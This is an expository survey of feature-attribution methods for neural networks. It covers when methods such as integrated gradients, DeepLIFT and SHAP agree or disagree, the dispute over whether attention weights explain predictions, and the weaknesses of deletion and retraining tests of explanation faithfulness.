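Some attribution methods that look unrelated are nearly the same calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (specifically ε-LRP) and DeepLIFT both pass the output score backwards through a network, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. Ancona and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that both are equivalent to a gradient method with one change to the chain rule. ε-LRP replaces the slope of a unit's nonlinear function $s$ at its input $z$ with the ratio $s(z)/z$. DeepLIFT replaces it with $(s(z) - s(\bar z))/(z - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the unit's input when the network processes the baseline.

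The most common nonlinear function, the ReLU, returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope equals $s(z)/z$, so in a network that uses only ReLUs, ε-LRP is the same as gradient times input. If the network also has no additive constants (biases), DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same scores. Integrated gradients does too, because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the slope is constant along the line from 0 to $x$. All four methods are therefore equivalent on this network, and their agreement is not independent evidence for any of them.

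The methods can disagree when a network has biases. For example, a network with a single ReLU can compute $\min(a+b, 1)$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. At (1, 1), ε-LRP gives (0, 0) and DeepLIFT gives (1/2, 1/2), so a vote among the six methods would tie three to three.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give the same scores on a linear model. They found a similar case in practice with a very shallow network that classified film reviews. All the methods gave equivalent scores, and summing the scores for a random group of words predicted almost perfectly how the output changed when those words were removed. Ancona and colleagues concluded that the network was behaving almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of its context. The agreement was therefore evidence about the model, but it couldn't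 show which method was best, since the methods don't differ on a linear model.

A broader result covers eight methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that each of them fits a simple model $g$ to the network $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $g$ is linear, and the loss $\ell$ measures the gap between the outputs or the gradients of $f$ and $g$. The eight methods are LIME, C-LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They differ only in the loss and in the neighbourhood, the set of changed inputs over which they fit $g$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise, while C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on copies with the same kind of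 noise. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved that these two converge to the same explanation, so their agreement on a particular network mainly confirms that the software works.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem explains why methods with different neighbourhoods so often disagree. However well a linear explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least

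$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x),$$

the distance between $f$ and the closest model in the class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models. If $f$ is itself linear, this distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, agreement between methods with different neighbourhoods is some evidence that one linear summary holds across both. The evidence is limited because all eight methods assume the linear form. None of them can express the fact that in $\min(a+b, 1)$ either input is sufficient. Other popular methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, do not fit the framework, so agreement between one of them and one of the eight does not follow from it.

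### Perfect agreement on a misleading score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that their designers regard as virtues. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the input and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get from $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. On a model of this additive kind, the two properties together determine every score:

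$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where the average is over the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore have to agree on any model without interactions between features, provided they use the same baseline.

Attribution methods can agree on a score that misleads the user. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls to 1 as the feature goes to 1. At $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives the feature a score of +1. A loan applicant might conclude from this that raising the feature further would help, when the output is falling at a rate of 2.

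The main theorem generalises this example. Fix an input, a feature, an interval around the feature's value, and two ways the model might behave inside the interval, such as rising or falling. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models in the class with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then for any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning scores into decisions,

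$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who tosses a coin instead of using the scores does equally well by this standard. The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the interval, and that the model class can combine either behaviour inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

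In one step of their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any score and any local behaviour, and construct a single model that behaves that way near the input and receives that score from every complete and linear method. All such methods can therefore agree exactly on a score unrelated to how the model behaves near the input.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from an attribution score, even when methods agree perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, which is a different claim. The theorem also does not cover every attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

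The theorem concerns the worst case over models, so a network trained on real data might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons not to assume this. For random models of the form $ax^n - x$, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time, under stated conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and compared the scores with the measured effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing, so agreement among them would have been little evidence that they were right.

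*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation tells a user about a function beyond what the prediction already revealed. With weak assumptions about the function, common explanations add nothing. They become informative if the user can assume that the function is simple or robust, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

### The dispute over attention weights

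The best-known argument from disagreement between attribution methods concerned attention. In many language models of the 2010s, an attention layer gave each position in a text a weight, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average of its activations at those positions. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over the words and treated it as an explanation of the prediction.

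In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions.

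Kendall's τ measures the correlation between two rankings as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. The average τ between attention weights and leave-one-out scores, which record the effect of deleting each word, ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention weights, by over 0.2 on average.

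Jain and Wallace's comparison with a simpler model is more informative than these figures. In a BiLSTM, the activations at one position can reflect every word in the text, so a large attention weight there need not mean that the word at that position matters. In the simpler model, each position's activations depend only on its own word, and the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The measures were the same for both models, so noise in the rankings alone is unlikely to explain the BiLSTM's lower correlation. A better explanation is that the BiLSTM's attention weights apply to mixtures of words, while gradients and deletions apply to single words, so they would be measuring different things.

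The gradients were also limited because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing them, which left out any effect a word had by changing the weights. Leave-one-out scores include that effect and gave similar results. Jain and Wallace said explicitly that neither measure should count as "ground truth" and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

Their other argument did not depend on a reference method. They randomly shuffled a trained model's attention weights and found that the prediction often barely changed. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction nearly the same. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with either set. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so a heat map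 of either set of weights would mislead. There were exceptions, such as predictions that a patient had diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words in the notes were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied only to this second argument. They called the correlation experiments "convincing". They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, detached from the part of the model that computes them, so no actual model produced the alternative weights. They also held that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

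Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so they dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of these, a set of posts about baseball and hockey. The second test retrained the model with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary between runs. On the diabetes data, they varied a good deal for negative cases, which made the alternative weights there less surprising.

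For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. This shows that the BiLSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words, since a person's list of useful words might also have helped the simpler model.

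In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while giving different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less dramatically than when Jain and Wallace changed them text by text. The simpler model also performed poorly with these adversarial weights, with an F1 score of 0.700 on the film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation in attention should be cautious, but that the weights do capture something meaningful about how words relate to predictions.

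*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both papers relied mainly on experiments and that neither side of the dispute had definitive theoretical support. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They isolate the components of attention that affect the output and report that these play a causal role in predictions. This claim is about interventions on the model, so it does not depend on whether attention agrees with gradients.

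### Agreement as evaluation

The correlation argument had more influence than Jain and Wallace's caveats about it. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) write that several groups later presented higher agreement with existing methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. For example, Mohankumar and colleagues modified a BiLSTM and reported that its attention weights then correlated better with integrated gradients.

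Neely and colleagues asked whether existing methods agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard. They compared attention, LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (based on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLIFT). They used two models, a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small version of the transformer BERT, and trained each model three times on each of five datasets. Two of the datasets were for judging the sentiment of film reviews and three were for comparing pairs of sentences. They then used the methods to explain 500 test examples from each dataset.

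The attribution methods had an average τ of 0.27 with one another and 0.17 with attention. Their average with one another was 0.43 on the BiLSTM but only 0.11 on DistilBERT. These figures exclude each method's comparison with its own SHAP variant, because the shared algorithm would inflate the averages.

| Pair | Average τ, BiLSTM | Average τ, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| A method and its own SHAP variant | 0.77 | 0.50 |
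| Other pairs of gradient-based methods | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| LIME and a gradient-based method | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Attention and any of the five | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The highest value, 0.97, was between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP for the BiLSTM on single sentences from film reviews. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP, but their average τ was only 0.28. On these figures, whether two methods share an algorithm predicts their agreement much better than whether they share an aim.

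Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading methods by agreement. Their later paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, gives three reasons. The first is that established methods agree so little with one another that it is hard to justify requiring attention to agree with them. In the DistilBERT results, attention agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed among themselves, so grading by agreement would have ranked attention first.

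But low agreement is compatible with the existence of one correct ranking. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 45% of word pairs differently. If one ranking is correct, one of the two methods must be wrong about each of those pairs. At least one method therefore gets 22% or more of all pairs wrong, and its τ with the correct ranking is at most about 0.55. So either most of these methods do poorly on DistilBERT, or there is no single correct ranking. Neely and colleagues choose the second explanation, but their correlations fit both.

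The second reason is that τ can be low even when explanations look alike. In one example, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average τ was 0.01. This happens because τ gives equal weight to every pair of words, including pairs where neither word matters. If two methods rank the three important words in a 20-word sentence identically at the top and order the other 17 at random, the expected τ is only 54/190, or 0.28, because 136 of the 190 pairs consist of two unimportant words. The study's overall average of 0.27 is therefore compatible with good agreement on the words a user would look at.

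This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* reports that Krishna and colleagues also found widespread disagreement when they compared only the top features. And unimportant words were present for both of Neely and colleagues' models, yet τ fell from 0.43 for the BiLSTM to 0.11 for DistilBERT. One would expect this drop if DistilBERT's predictions depend more on combinations of words, which no list of separate scores can capture. The BiLSTM figures fit the same explanation, since the methods agreed far more on film reviews, where a few strongly positive or negative words often settle the answer, than on pairs of sentences, where the model has to relate words to each other.

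The third and strongest reason is that there may be no single ideal explanation. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) supports this doubt with a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning one can be predicted from others. Models that perform equally well can then produce different rankings of the features.

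The objection does not apply when someone has specified the target, such as the exact Shapley values for a stated baseline. Neely and colleagues allow for this in their first paper by accepting rank correlation if a ground-truth ranking is available.

As a replacement, the first paper recommends a set of diagnostic tests, while the second puts more emphasis on people checking whether explanations match their intuition, with the tests as a possible supplement. But nobody has validated human intuition against the model either, and a match with it shows only that an explanation is plausible.

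### What disagreement shows

Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* reports that they found it a constant frustration for practitioners, and Han and colleagues add that practitioners resolve it with ad hoc rules such as personal preference. According to Schlegel and Hänsch's *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), Krishna and colleagues measured whether two methods pick the same top features, put them in the same order and give them the same sign. In Schlegel and Hänsch's summary, strong disagreement is a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks.

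That warning applies only to methods meant to measure the same thing, as Schuster and Boge require. Ancona and colleagues give the example of someone who puts \$100,000 in one investment and \$1,000 in another. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to \$1.05 and each dollar in the second grows to \$10. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, which is the correct ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. To explain where the final capital came from, gradient times input correctly ranks the first higher, since it produced \$105,000 and the second produced \$10,000.

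Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build this condition into their definition of disagreement. Two explanations can disagree only if they describe the same type of thing, such as a single prediction or the model's overall performance, and the same unit, such as single features or groups. They trace disagreement to differences in how methods fill in the features they leave out and in how much of an interaction between features they credit to each feature.

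For the second source they prove that if two methods fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. The function $\min(a+b, 1)$ shows how this works. Adding $a$ when $b$ is absent raises the output by 1. Adding it when $b$ is present raises the output by 0, which is the occlusion score. The Shapley value is 1/2. The interaction between the inputs is

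$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

The first score includes none of it, the Shapley value includes half and occlusion includes all of it. The disagreement is more useful here than any one score, because it shows that the two inputs can substitute for each other.

How a method fills in features matters when features are correlated. In one of Herbinger and colleagues' examples, the model is $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, and $X_4$ tends to be high when $X_3$ is high. If a method fills in $X_3$ without regard to $X_4$, the effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$. If it uses values of $X_3$ that are typical given $X_4$, the effect also includes the expected value of $X_3$. The first score reflects only how the model uses $X_4$, while the second also reflects the correlation between $X_4$ and $X_3$.

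Disagreement of this kind can arise within a single method. Schlegel and Hänsch used occlusion-style methods on a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the covered patches and what replaced them, and the resulting maps sometimes contradicted each other. Two studies that both report using occlusion may therefore have measured different things.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because each method makes different assumptions. This is right as long as nobody has said what the explanation is for. But a specific question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's estimate of a user's creditworthiness, has a correct answer, and some methods may get it wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that one can often answer such a question directly by changing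 the feature and rerunning the model.

### Making the methods agree

If interactions and correlated features cause attribution methods to disagree, reducing their influence can reduce the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues do this by dividing the data into regions, without changing the model. In their example, $X_1$ has an effect of $3x_1$ when $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ when $X_2 = -1$, so within each region the methods no longer disagree about $X_1$. Users also learn that the effect of $X_1$ reverses with $X_2$, which an average over all the data would hide.

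Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They add a penalty during training for disagreement between attribution methods. In outline, training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(f) + \lambda \, D\big(E_1(f, x),\, E_2(f, x)\big),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the explanations from two methods, $D$ measures how much they differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters relative to the task. This raises agreement, and a practitioner no longer has to choose between conflicting heat maps. One way for training to lower the penalty is to make the model more nearly linear around its inputs, and in that case the explanations may really be easier to trust.

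A low penalty does not guarantee this, however. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline agree on every ReLU network without biases, however complicated the network is. Such a network can compute $\min(a, b)$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ the output is 1, and both methods give the scores (1, 0), which attribute nothing to $b$. Yet setting $b$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A penalty on the difference between the two methods would already be zero for this model, so minimizing it would not change the model.

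## Are deletion tests independent of the methods they judge?

Setting $b$ to 0 in $\min(a, b)$ exposed an error shared by gradient times input and integrated gradients, without a third attribution method. Deletion tests apply the same idea on a larger scale by removing or replacing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues proposed a deletion test because they wanted an objective measure of heat map quality. They altered image regions in order of their scores and compared three attribution methods on three datasets, and layer-wise relevance propagation did best. All five authors had helped invent that method, so it matters whether the test was independent of it.

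### How the tests score an explanation

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for an input $x$ with $L$ features. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x_S$ for the input with only those features kept. If $S_l$ contains the $l$ features that an explanation ranks highest, the area over the perturbation curve is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{l=0}^{L} \left[ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_l}) \right],$$

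which testers then average over many inputs. A high value means that the output falls quickly as the top-ranked features disappear. Some versions stop after a fixed share of the features. The closely related deletion and insertion scores measure the area under the output curve as the tester removes features from the input, or adds them to an empty or blurred one.

Other tests use a single set $R$ of selected features:

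$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

A good set has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing it lowers the output, and low sufficiency, meaning that the set alone nearly preserves the output. These two criteria can conflict. Suppose $R = \{a\}$, both inputs equal 1, and removing an input replaces it with 0. For $\min(a+b, 1)$, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0, so $a$ alone fully preserves the output, but removing it has no effect. For $\min(a, b)$, both measures are 1, so removing $a$ has the largest possible effect, but $a$ alone gives an output of 0.

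Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For a vector of scores $\phi$ and a random change $I$ subtracted from the input,

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I \left[ \left( \phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)] \right)^2 \right].$$

The product $\phi \cdot I$ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop, so a low value means the prediction is close to the actual drop.

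### Deleting one word is leave-one-out attribution

Ju and colleagues argue that the tests contain another attribution method, although none of these formulas explicitly includes one. They call this the second "logic trap".

Write $\text{LOO}_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \{j\}})$ for the leave-one-out score of word $j$. Suppose a tester grades some other method by deleting only the word it ranks highest, $j^*$. The grade is

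$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \{j^*\}}) = \text{LOO}_{j^*},$$

which is the leave-one-out score of the chosen word. If "dull" has a leave-one-out score of 0.5 and "film" has 0.1, a method that ranks "dull" first gets 0.5 and a method that ranks "film" first gets 0.1. No method can do better than leave-one-out, which picks the word with the highest such score by construction.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that leave-one-out is also unbeatable on two published metrics. One records whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class. The other deletes each word separately and correlates the changes in output with a method's scores. Those changes are the leave-one-out scores, so this metric measures a method's agreement with leave-one-out. Infidelity also does this when every feature equals 1 and each random change sets one feature to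 0. It is then the average squared difference between a method's scores and the leave-one-out scores.

Leave-one-out is no longer guaranteed the best score when the tester deletes several words at once. Zhou and Shah tested a sentiment classifier on film-review sentences, using a version of comprehensiveness that, like AOPC, averages over every number of deletions. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, SHAP 0.612 and LIME 0.682. LIME also removes several words at a time, which may explain its advantage.

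Even a test with many deletions determines which explanation scores best, and one can search for that explanation directly. Zhou and Shah built up rankings one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step, and reached a score of 0.740. They ask why anyone who trusts the metric would use LIME instead of this search. Conversely, they point out that for any attribution method, one can define a metric on which it scores best, such as closeness to its own output.

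Zhou and Shah found little evidence that explanations found in this way exploit quirks of the metric. Their explanations also did well on average on other metrics and were competitive in tests with known answers. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce heat maps that do well on insertion and deletion. It had the best average score across four image classifiers, 0.494 against 0.455 for the next method, but came fifth on one of them. Optimising for a test in training does not guarantee the best score on it, because the network predicts a heat map for each new image without searching for the best one.

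A deletion test correctly measures that the output falls by 0.5 when someone deletes "dull". But the gradient is also a fact about the model, and that alone does not make it the standard for other methods. A tester needs a further reason to treat the effect of deletion as the measure of importance.

### Three methods and three winners

Ju and colleagues showed how much the choice of test can matter. They trained the language model BERT on the film-review dataset SST-2 and compared three attribution methods that alter the input in different ways. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces the word with others to which BERT assigns a high probability in that position and averages over them. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with a meaningless padding symbol and measuring how far the prediction is from changing class.

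The tests altered 20% of the words in each sentence. In all three rows below, a higher value is better.

| What the tester does | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the important words | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Replaces the important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | **0.978** | 0.928 |

Each method wins the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues got the same three winners when they measured the area under the curve instead. A researcher with a new method could therefore choose a test that favours it, perhaps without meaning to.

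The results are less arbitrary than they look with three different winners. HEDGE came last in all four tests that altered important words, whether by deletion or replacement. It won only when the tester altered the unimportant words, which tests whether the important words are enough to support the prediction rather than whether the prediction depends on them. The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is better evidence of circularity, since only the replacement changed. But Marg's lead in the second row is small, and the experiment covers one model and one dataset.

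### What should replace a deleted pixel?

A deletion test can remove a word from a sentence, but it usually has to give a pixel a new value instead, because image classifiers usually need a value for every pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the choice of value can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Replacing feature $i$ with 0 changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so methods that rank features by this product score best, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. Adding noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

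For example, suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 1 and 5. Replacing an input with 0 changes the output by 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second, while adding noise changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average. The two tests rank the features in opposite orders, even in this simple model.

Picard and colleagues found the same problem when they tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 11 kinds of replacement. The ranking of methods by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement. Møller and colleagues report a more stable ranking of three methods on another classifier. Their own method came first, RISE second and integrated gradients third, whether they used noise, zeros or blur. They had trained their method with these three replacements, so its first place is unsurprising. The order of the other two is more informative, though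 RISE's lead over integrated gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur.

A model may also behave strangely on an altered input because the input is unlike its training data, which is called the out-of-distribution problem. If a classifier's confidence in "dog" falls when a grey square covers the dog's ear, the ear may have mattered, or the unfamiliar square itself may have caused the drop. According to Picard and colleagues, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that outputs on such inputs depend partly on the model's random initialisation, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect.

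A stable ranking can hide this problem. In experiments by Picard and colleagues, changing the replacement values altered the insertion ranking much less than the deletion ranking. But insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. A method can therefore do well on insertion by quickly making the image look normal again.

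Picard and colleagues found that the standard replacements for deleted regions either left information in the image or made it unlike the training data. Realistic replacements can also leave information behind. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in missing regions will replace the snow with more snow, and the test will miss the feature the model relies on. Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image for each model that brings the activations in that model's second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data, but the image comes from feature visualisation, which is itself an interpretability technique, and they acknowledge doubts about its reliability.

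In language models, the results of a deletion test can depend on how much is removed as well as on what replaces it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that some tests remove more information for some attribution methods than for others, which makes the comparison unfair. It proposes correcting the scores for the expected loss of information.

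### Comparing the tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a deletion test on a network whose important inputs are already known. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that designing the data does not guarantee that we know which inputs a network uses. They trained a network on images with relevant objects at the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy while using only those at the edge. So they set the weights of a network by hand. It detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one. Every pixel in the coloured patches is therefore equally important.

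Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they found the pixels that supported the answer. They compared this true ranking with the rankings from three deletion-type metrics: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the summed scores of groups of pixels match the change in output when those pixels are removed. In a second version of the network, colours outside the designed set had unpredictable effects, as unfamiliar inputs can on a trained network. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the true ranking.

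| Metric | Unfamiliar colours have no effect | Unfamiliar colours have unpredictable effects |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar colours made all three metrics worse. Insertion worsened most, as one would expect if much of its score comes from unusual images. Even without the effect of unfamiliar inputs, insertion correlated with the truth at only 0.42 (first column), so those inputs are not the only problem.

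The experiment shows that a deletion test can be nearly unrelated to the truth in a case where the truth is clear. Its figures do not estimate how badly the metrics perform on trained networks, because Zhang and colleagues chose how the network would respond to unfamiliar colours. They say their design does not fully resemble a trained model.

### Do the rankings carry over to other models?

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, asked whether a method that scores best on one model also scores best on others. They ranked eight attribution methods in 26 settings, which combined six image classifiers, four datasets and two orders of removal (most important pixels first or least important first). They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

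Rankings for different models on the same data were strongly correlated in 2 of 18 comparisons. Rankings for the same type of model on different datasets were strongly correlated in 5 of 18. Rankings from the two orders of removal were strongly correlated in none of 9. The threshold for a strong correlation is demanding, though, since with eight methods, moving one method by four places lowers the correlation to 0.76.

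Some of this inconsistency may be real. An attribution method can be more faithful to one model than to another, so even a perfect test could rank methods differently for the two models. The two orders of removal also test different things, much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. The rankings are not just noise, because they hardly changed between late stages of the same training run. But a method's win on one classifier gives little reason to expect it to win on another.

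Duan and colleagues combined all 26 rankings into one, hoping that the biases of individual settings would largely cancel, but a bias that the settings share might not. The top three methods were gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which are nearly the same calculation on many networks. If the tests set removed pixels to values near zero, the proof by Picard and colleagues gives a reason to expect gradient times input and integrated gradients to do well whether or not they are the most faithful.

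### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to get around the out-of-distribution problem. As Duan and colleagues describe it, the tester computes attribution scores for every training and test image, removes the highest-scoring pixels from each, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

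ROAR needs a separate altered dataset and retraining for each attribution method, which Duan and colleagues consider too much computation for large comparisons. The more basic problem is that it measures the accuracy of the retrained model rather than the one being explained. Suppose the original model uses only feature $a$, and feature $b$ is an exact copy of $a$ in the data. A faithful explanation ranks $a$ first and gives $b$ no credit. After the tester removes $a$, the new model learns to use $b$ and is just as accurate, so the explanation appears to have failed. An explanation that named both features would score better, even though the original model ignores $b$. ROAR is therefore better suited to identifying which features in the data are needed for the task than which features a particular model uses.

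The new network may also learn from the pattern of removal. If a heat map outlines a dog accurately, removing its top pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues blamed such leaks for ROAR's inconsistent results under the two orders of removal. They proposed ROAD, which avoids retraining and fills in the missing pixels with a noisy estimate from their surroundings to make the hole's shape harder to detect. Duan and colleagues tested ROAD on two combinations of model and dataset with both orders of removal, and none of the resulting rankings were strongly correlated.

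### Different tests for different claims

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, gives a more favourable account of why the tests disagree. It first shows how completely they can disagree, using a model with four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 20. Setting one feature to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations of this output. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

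| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test, and any two of the tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders, which the paper calls rank non-equivalence. The first explanation has a perfect infidelity score because it consists of the leave-one-out scores, and infidelity here compares scores with the effects of changing one feature at a time. But its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own. Every model output in this example is exact, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement.

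Shanklin and colleagues then write many such tests in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, f) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu} \left[ \ell(\omega; f) \right].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these scores into a single number. The tests differ only in their choice of $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$.

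| Test | Altered inputs ($\nu$) | Favourable response ($\ell$) | Combination ($\mathcal{A}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Output falls | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked sets of several sizes removed | Output falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Change matches the one the scores predict | Average |
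| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size replaced | Change tracks the summed scores | Correlation |

Remove and retrain does not fit this form, because it changes the model as well as the input.

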